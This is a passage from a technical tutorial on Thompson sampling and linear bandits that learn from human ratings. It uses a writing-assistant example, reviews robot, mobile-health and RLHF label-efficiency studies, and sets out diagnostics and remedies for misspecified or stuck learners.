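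In Raj's data, partial pooling did slightly worse than the single line at around three ratings per person, but beat it from about five. Completely separate lines needed about twenty ratings per person to match the single line.

If one reply has to serve everybody, as in the shared inbox, the designer still has to decide how much each person's model counts in choosing which draft to show. Averaging the models' weights gives everyone an equal say, so a colleague who scores ten times as many drafts does not get ten times the influence.

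### A bias that all raters share

Suppose the colleagues cannot check the facts in a draft, and they give higher scores to drafts that sound confident. The assistant has no feature for confidence. Draft A is worth 0.4 to the company. Draft B is worth 0.2, but it promises the client a delivery date that nobody has verified, which raises its average score from 0.2 to 0.7.

After 100 scores for each draft, with σ² = 0.25 and the prior N(0, I), the estimates are 0.40 for A and 0.70 for B, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Only about one draw in 90,000 ranks A first, and more scores will only make such draws rarer. The assistant therefore shows B almost every time and loses 0.2 points of real value per email, while its regret measured in approval is almost zero.

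None of the repairs helps. Rater offsets can't correct a bias that is specific to the draft. Partial pooling puts everything the raters share into θ̄, including the bias. Learned variances make matters slightly worse. If one colleague checks the dates and scores B at 0.2 on average, her scores differ from the assistant's prediction by half a point beyond noise. Her apparent variance for B doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, so the assistant halves the weight of the only accurate scores it has.

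Adding confidence as a third feature helps only partly. If confident wording varies separately from warmth, the assistant can learn that it raises scores by 0.5, but not whether raters are biased toward it or confident replies really are better for the company. As with Ana and Ben's separate drafts, the data determine only a sum, here of real value and bias, and the prior determines how to divide it. If each part has prior mean 0 and variance 0.25, the assistant attributes 0.25 to each, with a standard deviation of 0.35 that no number of scores can reduce. This model at least represents the uncertainty, but Thompson sampling would keep exploring in vain because of it.

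Raters can agree with each other and still share a bias. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments on questions about hate speech. The models agreed well on whether a comment called for violence, scoring 0.76 on a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, but they used that question's answer categories in an inconsistent order. They also set a much higher bar for calling a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal than the scale built from human ratings did. The models' agreement with each other would not have revealed this higher bar. The result does not measure how strongly human raters share biases, and the comparison alone cannot show which group is right.

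Evidence about real value has to come from outside the scores. The company can record what happened after each reply, such as whether the client had to write again or the order arrived on the promised date. It can also ask someone with more time and access to the order system to check a random sample of drafts. If each check measures real value with half a point of noise, the average of 25 checks of draft B estimates its value to within about 0.1, enough to detect a bias of 0.5. The sample must also include some A drafts, which the assistant almost never shows by then.

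In a controlled edit, colleagues score two versions of the same draft, assigned at random, one with a firm promise and one with a cautious estimate. The difference in scores measures how much they reward confident wording. The company can then decide whether that wording benefits its clients.

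## Experiments and deployments with human feedback

### A robot in a shopping mall

Researchers have mostly tested bandit algorithms on robots in controlled settings, but *What you reward is what you learn* describes a 12-day deployment in a Japanese shopping mall, where a small humanoid robot gave directions and chatted in more than 1,400 encounters. At the start of each encounter, Thompson sampling picked one of six speaking styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. Each style had its own success rate with a Beta posterior rather than a linear reward model, so a result for one style did not affect the estimates for the others.

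The researchers ran the learner three times, each time with a different definition of success:

- The visitor rated the conversation 6 or 7 out of 7.
- The conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks.
- The visitor spoke at least twice.

Visitors entered the ratings on a tablet. For the other two definitions, three of the researchers watched each conversation remotely and took a majority vote. Each run was meant to start with five encounters per style and continue to 480 in total, but the third has only 467 because of missing data. A further run of 450 encounters gave every style an equal chance of being chosen, and its results are available under all three definitions. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the share of encounters in which the learner chose each style.

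| Style | High rating: learner | High rating: equal chance | Closed politely: learner | Closed politely: equal chance | Spoke twice: learner | Spoke twice: equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41% (9%) | 42% | 33% (20%) | 27% | 60% (42%) | 41% |
| Slow, detailed | 49% (8%) | 40% | 0% (2%) | 29% | 25% (2%) | 51% |
| Normal, concise | 63% (20%) | 63% | 39% (31%) | 24% | 56% (21%) | 47% |
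| Normal, detailed | 61% (50%) | 57% | 36% (22%) | 43% | 50% (4%) | 64% |
| Fast, concise | 38% (3%) | 74% | 39% (24%) | 50% | 44% (6%) | 67% |
| Fast, detailed | 56% (9%) | 72% | 0% (2%) | 47% | 60% (25%) | 76% |
| All encounters | 57% | 58% | 36% | 37% | 57% | 58% |

The learner favoured a different style under each definition of reward, and the researchers conclude that the choice of reward determines which style it learns. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each definition had only one run and the leading styles in each run were nearly tied. For ratings, the leading styles scored 63% over 98 encounters and 61% over 240, a two-point gap with a standard error of about six points. When styles are this close, Thompson sampling can favour different ones in two runs with the same reward. In the equal-chance run, the two fast styles came first and second under all three definitions.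 The order of the other styles did vary with the definition, and normal speed with concise answers came third for ratings but last for polite endings.

The bottom row shows no gain from learning, but the learner's runs took place mostly on weekdays and the equal-chance run mainly on holidays, so the researchers decided that a fair comparison would be difficult. The two crowds do seem to have differed. Fast, concise speech earned a high rating in 6 of 16 encounters in the learner's run and in 56 of 76 in the equal-chance run, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing the rule at random for each visitor would have avoided the problem, but an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 57% to 62% would require about 1,500 encounters per rule.

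The two zeros in the table are based on very few encounters. When the reward was a polite ending, the slow and fast detailed styles each failed in their first five trials. With a uniform prior, a draw for a style that has failed five times exceeds 39%, the best style's success rate, only about once in twenty rounds. The learner tried the two styles seven more times in total and failed each time. In the equal-chance run, 47% of conversations in the fast, detailed style closed politely, which counts against the researchers' suggestion that long answers prevent a conversation from closing cleanly.

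The researchers also coded the videos for the visitors' circumstances and fitted a regression with interactions between style and context. They report that people on their own gave lower ratings than groups, but that coefficient applies only to the baseline style, which was slow and concise. Adding the interaction for normal, detailed speech reverses the sign, so with that style the odds of a high rating were about 1.5 times as large for someone alone as for a group. Five of the 41 coefficients in the ratings model were significant at the 5% level, and about two would be by chance. These effects are therefore best treated as candidates for context features. A linear learner could include products of style and group size and test them as it learns.

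### Mobile-health trials

Mobile-health systems such as HeartSteps, which promotes physical activity, use data from people's phones and wearable devices to send them short messages encouraging healthier behaviour. Brooks, Durham and colleagues (2025), in *Generator-Mediated Bandits*, describe Thompson sampling as central to the design of such systems. One reason is that each message has a known probability of being chosen, which researchers need to estimate the message's effect later.

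The program can estimate each message's probability by drawing many sets of weights from the same posterior and counting how often that message wins. If the writing assistant has received two scores and only drafts A and B are available, 1,000 draws would estimate B's 11% chance to within about one percentage point. Brooks and colleagues note that the program can do this after the study, when more computing power is available, or calculate the probabilities during the study and sample messages directly from them.

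To limit the probabilities, a designer has to calculate them before each choice. If every draft must have at least a 20% chance of being chosen, B's share rises from 11% to 20%. This lowers the expected score by about 0.1 points per email, because B's estimated score is 1.05 points below A's, but the study collects nearly twice as many scores for B.

Many of these systems first decide whether to send a message. Brooks and colleagues suggest using one learner for that decision and a second to choose the content. The second learner then updates only when the system sends a message.

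### When a language model writes the message

So far, the writing assistant has chosen among finished drafts. It could instead choose an instruction, such as "keep it short" or "be friendly", and send the user whatever a language model writes from it. The user responds to the text, which can vary even when the instruction is the same. Brooks and colleagues call this a generator-mediated bandit.

Their method uses two models. The first describes which text features each instruction tends to produce in a given context, and the second predicts the reward from the features of the text. If the second model is linear, the learner draws θ and picks the instruction with the highest value of

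$$\tilde\theta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\mid\text{instruction},\text{context}].$$

Suppose "keep it short" produces average features of (0.9, 0.1) and "be friendly" produces (0.3, 0.9). Under the draw (0.072, 0.382) from the running example, the instructions have predicted scores of 0.10 and 0.37, so the assistant asks for a friendly reply. It then updates its posterior with the features of the reply it sent. If "keep it short" produces a long, gushing reply and the user dislikes it, the assistant revises its estimate for warmth, whereas a learner that tracked only the instructions would lower its estimate for "keep it short".

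The assistant can learn the first model before it meets any users by running the language model many times and measuring the output. Let K be the number of instructions, C the number of contexts and *d* the number of text features. Let σ₂ be the noise in the scores and σ₁ the spread in expected reward among texts from the same instruction. Up to logarithmic factors, Brooks and colleagues bound the Bayesian regret as follows:

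| Method | Regret bound | With C = 10, K = 20, *d* = 5 and σ₁ = σ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling, separate estimate for each instruction and context | (σ₁ + σ₂)√(CKT) | 28√T |
| Both models learned from users | σ₁√(CKT) + σ₂*d*√T | 19√T |
| Text model learned beforehand | σ₂*d*√T | 5√T |

The last bound assumes a very accurate text model. With these numbers and 1,000 messages, the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution must be at most 0.000025. If the features were Gaussian and only their averages were unknown, reaching that accuracy would take about 100,000 generated texts for each instruction in each context. The requirement comes from a worst-case proof, so a less accurate model may still work well.

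The experiments were simulations with no human participants. They were modeled on a 2023 study that supported the mental health of medical interns, and took their reward coefficients from its data. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the messages. In the simplest test, the reward was a linear function of the message's optimism, plus noise. Over 250 runs per method, both versions of the new method had lower regret than standard Thompson sampling, especially the version with a text model learned beforehand. In a harder test, that version's regret stayed stable as the number of instructions grew, while the version that learned both models from users did noticeably worse.

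The method can also do worse than standard Thompson sampling if it measures the wrong features. When Brooks and colleagues replaced optimism with other qualities of the text, the learner still performed well if the substitute was strongly correlated with optimism, but did worse than the standard method if the correlation was low. A learner that estimates each instruction's reward separately can identify one that works whatever the reason, which is impossible for a learner that predicts rewards from irrelevant features. Adding an indicator for each instruction to the feature vector would let the linear model learn the effects of both the features and the individual instructions, but it would also have more weights to estimate.

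Brooks and colleagues also tested a neural reward model, using an ensemble to approximate the posterior. All these comparisons are between versions of Thompson sampling, so they don't show whether sampling beats greedy choice.

### Fewer labels for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Each choice is one label, and labels are expensive. In the usual procedure, which researchers call passive, the two replies are two samples from the language model.

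Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested whether choosing the pair more carefully would save labels. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano model wrote 100 replies, and one of four rules picked two of them:

- Passive sampling ignored all previous labels.
- Boltzmann exploration favoured replies with high estimated rewards but had no measure of uncertainty.
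- "Infomax" picked the pair whose outcome was most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling drew two reward functions and took the best reply under each.

The reward model passed features from Gemini Nano's frozen layers through small neural networks, so it was not linear. The last two rules used an ensemble of ten such networks to represent uncertainty.

A simulator provided the labels, using a larger reward model based on Gemini Pro and trained on human preference data from Anthropic. This model agreed with about 75% of the human choices in held-out data. The simulator chose at random according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy. When asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer only 62% of the time on average, as expected if it chose the better reply about three times in four.

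Double Thompson sampling performed best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the level that passive sampling reached with 30,000. It also beat Boltzmann exploration by a wide margin, which was the best of the many rules without uncertainty estimates that Dwaracherla and colleagues tried. They show the saving in labels over Boltzmann only in a graph, without giving a number.

One prompt shows how the uncertainty estimates helped. The simulator preferred one reply to the other 57.5% of the time. The double Thompson sampling learner at times ranked the other reply higher, but its uncertainty range still included the right answer, and its estimate eventually became correct. The Boltzmann learner did not recover. The two kinds of reward model predicted single choices about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting choices jointly, so accuracy on individual labels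 is not enough to show that a reward model is suitable for exploration.

### Training the language model at the same time

In that experiment the language model never changed. After collecting the labels, the system generated 100 replies to each test prompt and used the one its reward model scored highest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, also trained the language model as the labels arrived. They used three models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise online posts. The reward model was again an ensemble of neural networks on frozen features, and a publicly available reward model served as the rater.

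Their method needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as passive collection with the same continual training. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of this reduction, because the method also trained the language model on artificial labels from its own ensemble. A test on the smallest model showed that both components helped. In the same test, the approach of Dwaracherla and colleagues stopped improving once its reward model had converged, because the fixed language model could not produce better replies.

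Liu and colleagues compared their method with APL and XPO, which encourage exploration without an ensemble. APL needed many fewer labels than passive collection on the smallest model but did about the same on the largest. XPO ended slightly ahead of passive collection on the smallest model and behind it on the larger ones. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the rater, APL started fast but passive collection overtook it, and XPO finished ahead of passive collection. Liu and colleagues' method came first with both raters, but the change in how the other two ranked suggests that results from one simulator may not carry over to another, let alone to people.

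The best rule also depended on the purpose of the labels. If the replies go to real users, both should be good, and double Thompson sampling gave the best replies during training. If paid raters provide the labels, a poor reply does no harm as long as the comparison is informative. Here, Liu and colleagues chose the first reply by Thompson sampling and the second to make the outcome of the comparison as uncertain as possible. With the same number of labels, this produced a better final model than either double Thompson sampling or choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome.

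In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt. They then used an ensemble of 100 neural networks to choose the pair of replies whose outcome was most uncertain, so their method is not Thompson sampling. A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied the labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

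That tenfold saving is relative to a procedure that collects every label from the original, untrained model. Continual training without uncertainty estimates also did much better than this procedure. Earlier versions of the training rule improved for a while and then collapsed, so Asghari and colleagues had to modify it. They plot a further gain from choosing uncertain pairs but do not state how many labels that step saves. The paper also omits details needed to reproduce the results.

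Asghari and colleagues project that the saving will reach 1,000-fold at a million labels. They fit a curve to each method's results and extend the curve for ordinary RLHF from 200,000 labels to a billion. Under their formula, the number of labels ordinary RLHF needs grows as a power of the number the new method needs, and the reported figures imply a power of about 2.2. The projection is too sensitive to this power to use for planning, since a power of 1.8 would reduce the saving at a million labels to about 230-fold.

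Dwaracherla and colleagues found that picking the most uncertain pair worked well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Liu and colleagues found the reverse for paid labelling. The difference may come from whether the language model stays fixed or keeps improving. If it stays fixed, an uncertain pair can consist of two poor replies, and the label doesn't help the learner find a good one. If it keeps improving, most of its replies are fairly good, so labels on uncertain pairs are less likely to be wasted. The experiments also differed in other ways, and none tested this explanation separately.

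### Sampling compared with simpler rules

| Study | Source of scores | Reward model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What you reward is what you learn* | Visitors and observers | Separate success rates | Equal chance for every style | No gain, but on different kinds of day |
| Brooks and colleagues | Simulator based on an earlier study | Linear and neural | Standard Thompson sampling | Lower regret, unless the text features were wrong |
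| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulator | Neural ensemble | Passive collection, Boltzmann | About a tenth of the labels of passive collection; clear gain over Boltzmann |
| Liu and colleagues | Two simulators | Neural ensemble | Passive collection, APL, XPO | A half to a fifth of the labels of passive collection |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulator | Neural ensemble | RLHF with labels collected in advance | Under a tenth of the labels, without Thompson sampling |

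Thompson sampling's clearest advantage over a rule without uncertainty estimates is over Boltzmann exploration, in experiments with simulated raters. These raters don't get tired or change their standards, and the Gemini simulators choose according to the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learners fit. A person who prefers whichever reply appears first on the screen would not follow that formula.

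In all three language-model studies, the same simulated rater provided the labels and graded the final model. If the simulator gives high scores to confident replies regardless of their accuracy, a method that learns this faster will appear to need fewer labels. The measured savings in labels therefore show how quickly a method learns the simulator's scoring, including its mistakes. A separate group of human judges could check whether the trained model's replies are better.

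In Chapelle and Li's test on news articles, Thompson sampling beat the other rules when updates were hourly. This is stronger evidence that sampling works with people, because the test used real clicks and compared all the rules on the same visitors. However, a click is a much simpler response than a judgement between two long replies, and the visitors weren't trying to teach the system anything.

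## Checking a running learner

An assistant with the wrong prior, noise variance or features still updates its posterior and picks drafts, so an operator can't detect the error from its ordinary output. The operator has to check for it first in simulations, then in the live system's prediction errors and choice probabilities, and finally in the logged data.

### Simulation before launch

The first simulation checks the program for bugs. The operator draws true weights θ from the prior, generates scores with the assumed noise, and runs the assistant on them. The assistant's assumptions then all hold, so (θ − μ)ᵀΛ(θ − μ), the squared distance from the posterior mean to the true weights, weighted by Λ, should average *d* in every round. With two features and 1,000 runs, an average outside 1.87 to 2.13 suggests a bug. Counting each score twice, for example, would push the average towards 4.

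This simulation can't reveal a bad prior. For the designer who gave the warmth weight a prior mean of −1 and a variance of 0.01, practically no simulated user likes warmth, so the assistant appears to do well. A run with true weights (0.4, 0.8) shows that the assistant never tries a warm draft. The second set of simulations should therefore use weights that are unlikely under the prior, including some several prior standard deviations from the mean and some that represent tastes opposite to the expected ones. These runs give a better estimate of how much reward a wrong prior is likely to lose than the loose bound of Simchowitz and colleagues does.

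The third set changes the noise. If the assistant assumes a standard deviation of 0.5, the operator can generate scores with standard deviations of 1 and 2, then 0.25 and 0.125. The smaller values matter too, because Hamidi and Bayati found a case where the learner gets stuck even when the scores have no noise.

The average regret over runs can hide a serious failure. If one run in fifty gets stuck and loses 400 points while the others lose 10, the average is only about 18. The operator should look at the worst runs individually.

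Simulations can also compare designs. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, which used linear Thompson sampling to decide twice a day whether to send people a prompt about brushing their teeth. Before the trial, in simulators built from earlier studies, one reward model for all participants did better than a separate model for each. After the trial, the researchers built a new simulator from the data of 72 participants, including the dates on which they joined, and reran the comparison 500 times. The shared model again did better, but only slightly, scoring 69.7 seconds against 69.4 on their measure of brushing quality. For the quarter of participants who brushed worst, the two designs were indistinguishable.

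### Prediction errors during operation

Each new score tests the prediction the assistant made before seeing it. Dividing the error by its predicted standard deviation gives

$$u=\frac{r-\phi^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}},$$

with μ and Σ taken from just before the update. If the prior and noise model are right, each *u* has a standard normal distribution given the history, however the assistant chose its drafts, so the squares average 1.

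In the running example, the first score gives *u* = 0.8/√1.25 ≈ 0.72 and the second gives *u* = −0.584/√0.962 ≈ −0.60. A single value is informative only if it is extreme, and a correct model produces one at least as close to zero as −0.60 about 45% of the time. If the user had given draft D a −3, *u* would have been −3.45, and a correct model produces a value at least that far from zero only about once in 1,800 scores. The average of *n* squared values has a standard deviation of √(2/*n*), so after 100 scores an average between about 0.72 and 1.28 is unremarkable.

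An average well above 1 means the assistant is overconfident. After many scores, nearly all the predicted variance is noise, so a lasting average of 4 suggests the real noise has twice the assumed standard deviation. A prior that is too narrow mainly raises the early values, provided later scores correct it. Missing features and changing tastes also raise the average. An average well below 1 usually means that σ² is too high or, if only the early values are low, that the prior is too wide. Scores cut off by the end of the slider can also lower the average.

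The operator should also average *u*, without squaring it, for each kind of draft, each rater and each month. These averages should be near zero. Errors that are mostly positive for legal emails and mostly negative for the rest can cancel in the overall average, but they show that the model lacks a feature.

### Telling a stuck learner from a settled one

The smallest eigenvalue of the precision matrix Λ is the precision of the assistant's estimate along the least certain direction in weight space. After two scores in the running example, the eigenvalues are 7.4 and 2.6. The smaller one belongs to the direction (1, −2), where the posterior standard deviation is 1/√2.6 ≈ 0.62. Without discounting, new scores never lower this eigenvalue.

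A settled learner and a stuck learner both show the same draft nearly every time. Suppose only drafts A and B are available, with true averages of 0.4 and 0.8. One assistant assumes the correct σ² of 0.25 and has settled on B. Another assumes 0.01, got a 0 the only time it showed B, and keeps showing A. With the average scores at their true values otherwise, their records might look like this:

| | Settled, email 100 | Settled, email 1,000 | Stuck, email 100 | Stuck, email 1,000 |
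|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual draft | B | B | A | A |
| Scores for the other draft | 6 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest eigenvalue of Λ | 25 | 49 | 101 | 101 |
| Chance of the other draft | 1 in 44 | 1 in 440 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Average of *u*² | About 1 | About 1 | About 25 | About 25 |

The stuck assistant has the larger eigenvalue, because it treats one score as a hundred units of precision. The eigenvalue's trend is more informative than its size. The settled assistant still tries A occasionally, and each trial reduces its uncertainty about A. The stuck assistant keeps learning about A, while its uncertainty about B and its chance of showing B hardly change.

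The operator can remove the effect of the assumed prior and noise by computing the smallest eigenvalue of the plain sum of φφᵀ over all scored drafts. Here it equals the number of scores for the less-tested draft, which is 12 for the settled assistant and 1 for the stuck one. If the assistant keeps choosing to show nothing, φ is zero each time and even the largest eigenvalue stops growing.

Every successful learner eventually has a low chance of showing the other draft, so a low chance alone is not enough for an alarm. An uneven posterior is not enough either, because the settled assistant also has one. It rarely shows A, so its thinness is close to the maximum of 1.41.

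The direct test is to show the neglected draft about twenty times. With half a point of noise, the average of twenty scores is typically within 0.11 of the true value, which is easily accurate enough to correct an estimate of 0 for a draft worth 0.8. If B were worth 0, the test would lower the total score by about 8 points.

### Faults in the surrounding software

A learner can also fail because it receives the wrong data. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports two such faults in Oralytics. In one, the learner exceeded a limit on data requests as more participants joined, and got empty replies. In the other, the main controller stopped waiting before it had received every participant's schedule, and sent some people a blank one.

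One monitoring system grades problems by urgency. The most urgent, such as sending a participant far too many prompts or failing to save values to the database, endanger participants or the trial data. Less urgent problems stop the learner from personalising its choices, and the rest are only recorded for later analysis.

Oralytics also had fallbacks. Each day the learner prepared a schedule for the next 70 days, so the app could use the last one it had received when the service was down. This happened for 23 participants in November 2023 and 24 in January 2024. If the learner couldn't build a schedule, it sent prompts with probability one half. Similarly, if the writing assistant can't load its posterior, it could pick a draft at random and log the probabilities it used. Despite the fallbacks in Oralytics, an engineering fault made the data of 7 of its 79 participants unusable.

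### When the reward is not linear

Suppose a user likes brevity and warmth separately but thinks replies that are both very brief and very warm sound insincere. Draft A averages 0.4 and draft B averages 0.8. A new draft E, with features (1, 1), averages 0.6, but a linear model would predict 1.2, so the missing interaction term is −0.6.

After 100 scores for each of the three drafts, with the prior N(0, I) and σ² = 0.25, the estimated weights are about (0.20, 0.60), each with a standard deviation of 0.04. The assistant predicts 0.80 for E and 0.60 for B, and about one posterior draw in two million ranks B above E. It therefore shows E and loses 0.2 per email. The values of the scores don't affect the width of the posterior, so the assistant's confidence is no evidence that the model fits.

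In this example, further scores for E lower the estimates until the learner occasionally picks B, and B's scores then correct the ranking. By a rough calculation, this takes several thousand emails.

The overall check on prediction errors barely detects the problem. The average of *u*² settles near 1.16, about two standard deviations above 1 for 300 scores. Averaging the residuals for each draft works much better. On average, the scores are 0.2 above the prediction for A and B and 0.2 below it for E, each with a standard error of 0.05. To confirm the cause, the operator adds brevity times warmth as a third feature and refits the model. The new weight is about −0.6, nearly seven standard deviations from zero.

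With twenty features, about nine of the 190 possible products would lie more than two standard deviations from zero by chance. A threshold of about 3.7 standard deviations allows for this. The operator should also run the test while A and B still get scores, because if the assistant shows only E, the model adjusts to fit E and the residuals return to zero.

### What regret theory says about approximate linearity

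Regret theory handles nonlinear rewards by assuming that some weights predict every action's expected reward to within ε. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) notes that only deviations outside the span of the features make the model wrong, because different weights can account for the rest. In the example, the best weights leave an error of 0.2 for each draft, so ε is 0.2.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove that for K actions an algorithm can keep regret to at most the order of

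$$\sqrt{dT\log(KT)}+\varepsilon\sqrt d\;T\log T .$$

The first term, divided by T, shrinks to zero as T grows, but the second leaves a loss of order ε√*d* per round, up to logarithmic factors. They show that this loss is unavoidable in the worst case when K is comparable to T. Their algorithm eliminates actions in phases, so the upper bound doesn't automatically apply to Thompson sampling. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) cites a similar guarantee that holds when the list of actions changes and ε is unknown. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) describes a loss proportional to εT as unavoidable under this kind of error.

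The factor √*d* can turn a small error ε into a much larger loss. Lattimore and colleagues show that, with *d* = 100 features and no noise, scoring some 630 well-chosen drafts is enough to find one within about 2ε(1 + √(2*d*)) of the best. For ε = 0.01, that is a loss of up to about 0.30. Getting the loss much closer to ε can require scoring nearly every draft.

Ordinary prediction has no such penalty. If the training and test drafts come from the same distribution, the average squared error is of order *d*/*n* + ε² for *n* scores. But a learner that picks the draft with the highest prediction tends to pick drafts that its model overrates, so a low average error on past drafts is weak evidence that it will choose well.

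More data may never correct a wrong model. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling with two candidate models and two actions. Suppose action A is worth 0.4 and action B is worth 0.8. The first model predicts 0.4 for A and 0 for B, and the second predicts 0 for A and 0.8 for B. Scores for A support the first model, which recommends A, and scores for B support the second, which recommends B. The posterior becomes certain of one model, and which one depends partly on luck. If it settles on the first, the learner keeps choosing A and gets 0.4 less reward per round than it would from B.

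Now suppose the models predict scores of (1.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 1.2) for actions A and B. The first model recommends A, but A's scores support the second model, which recommends B, and B's scores support the first. The posterior moves back and forth forever, and regret again grows in proportion to T. A linear model with a Gaussian posterior allows many more weights than these two candidates, but the example shows that persistent switching between actions can indicate a wrong model as well as real uncertainty.

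### Analysing the log afterwards

Plain averages from the log have the bias described earlier, because the assistant stops showing drafts that score badly at first. Suppose a draft scores +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the assistant shows it a second time only if the first score was +1. The average is −1 half the time. Otherwise it is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the expected average is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0.5 = −0.25, although the true value is zero. Hamidi and Bayati cite work by Nie and colleagues showing that many bandit algorithms produce averages that are too low for this reason.

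Inverse-probability weighting corrects the bias by dividing each score by the chance that the assistant would show that draft. To estimate what a different rule would have earned, let *p*ₜ be the chance of the draft shown in round *t*, and π(aₜ) the chance that the other rule would have given it. The estimate is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\,\frac{\pi(a_t)}{p_t}.$$

For the rule "always show B", π is 1 in rounds that showed B and 0 in the others. Three rounds with only A and B available might give:

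| Email | Draft shown | Its chance | Score | Term for "always A" | Term for "always B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Average | | | | 0.53 | 0.83 |

In the third round, B had a 20% chance of being chosen, so its score counts five times to make up for the four times in five that B would not be chosen. Weighting scores this way makes every term correct on average, even though the chances depend on earlier scores.

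The estimates can be very noisy. If B's chance in the third round had been 5%, the estimate for "always B" would have been 3.33, which is beyond the end of the slider. A minimum choice probability limits the weights. For a draft with an average score of 0.8 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, 1,000 rounds give a standard error of about 0.06 if its chance of being chosen is always 20%, but 0.30 if it is always 1%. Oralytics kept its probabilities away from 0 and 1 to allow this kind of analysis later. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds also reduces the variance, but adds a small bias. For the rounds in the table, it gives 0.48 for A and 0.50 for B.

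The assistant should log each choice probability when it makes the choice. Jeunen reports that Netflix researchers saw the difficulty of computing these probabilities as the main drawback of Thompson sampling, and gives formulas for recomputing them. Recomputing them requires the posterior from the moment of choice, so the log must record when the assistant showed each draft and when each score arrived. Jeunen's simulations recovered the value of a Thompson sampling rule from data collected by a different rule with explicit probabilities. They don't show how well the method works when some logged probabilities are nearly zero.

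Trella and colleagues also save random seeds, code versions and the raw sensor data behind each reward. For the writing assistant, the raw data would be the text of every draft, which the operator needs to compute any feature added later.

The Oralytics researchers used their simulator to check whether apparent learning in the trial was real. For 16 combinations of circumstances, they tracked the estimated benefit of a prompt divided by its posterior standard deviation. One combination was mornings after a week of poor brushing and frequent prompts, when the user hadn't opened the app the day before. In that case the ratio rose during the trial, as if the learner had found that prompts helped. But 500 simulated trials in which prompts had no benefit in those circumstances produced very similar values, so the apparent learning was probably chance. In two other cases, one where prompts seemed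 to help and one where they didn't, the real values moved away from the simulated ones. This is reasonable evidence of learning, although a few of 16 cases can stand out by luck.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In simulation, true weights too far from the posterior mean although all assumptions hold | Bug in the update | Run the two-score example and compare every number | Fix the program before launch |
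| *u*² averages well above 1 throughout | σ² too low | Have one user score the same draft several times | Raise σ² or learn it |
| *u*² averages well below 1 throughout | σ² too high, or scores cut off by the slider | Repeat scores, and count those at the ends of the scale | Lower σ², or model the cut-off |
| *u*² high only in the first rounds | Prior too narrow or badly centred | Compare new users' first scores with the prior's predictions | Widen or recentre the prior |
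| Errors share a sign for one kind of draft | Missing feature | Add the feature and test its weight | Keep it, and rebuild Λ and *h* from the log |
| Errors share a sign in recent weeks | Changing tastes | Fit old and recent scores separately | Discount old scores or add process noise |
| One draft repeated, few scores for its rival, flat uncertainty about the rival | Stuck learner | Show the rival about twenty times | Correct the prior or σ², and set a minimum choice probability |
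| Weighted estimates jump when one score is removed | Choice probabilities near zero | List the largest weights | Set a minimum probability, and divide by the sum of the weights |
| Empty features or sudden gaps in the scores | Software fault | Compare the logs of the separate services | Use a fallback with logged probabilities |
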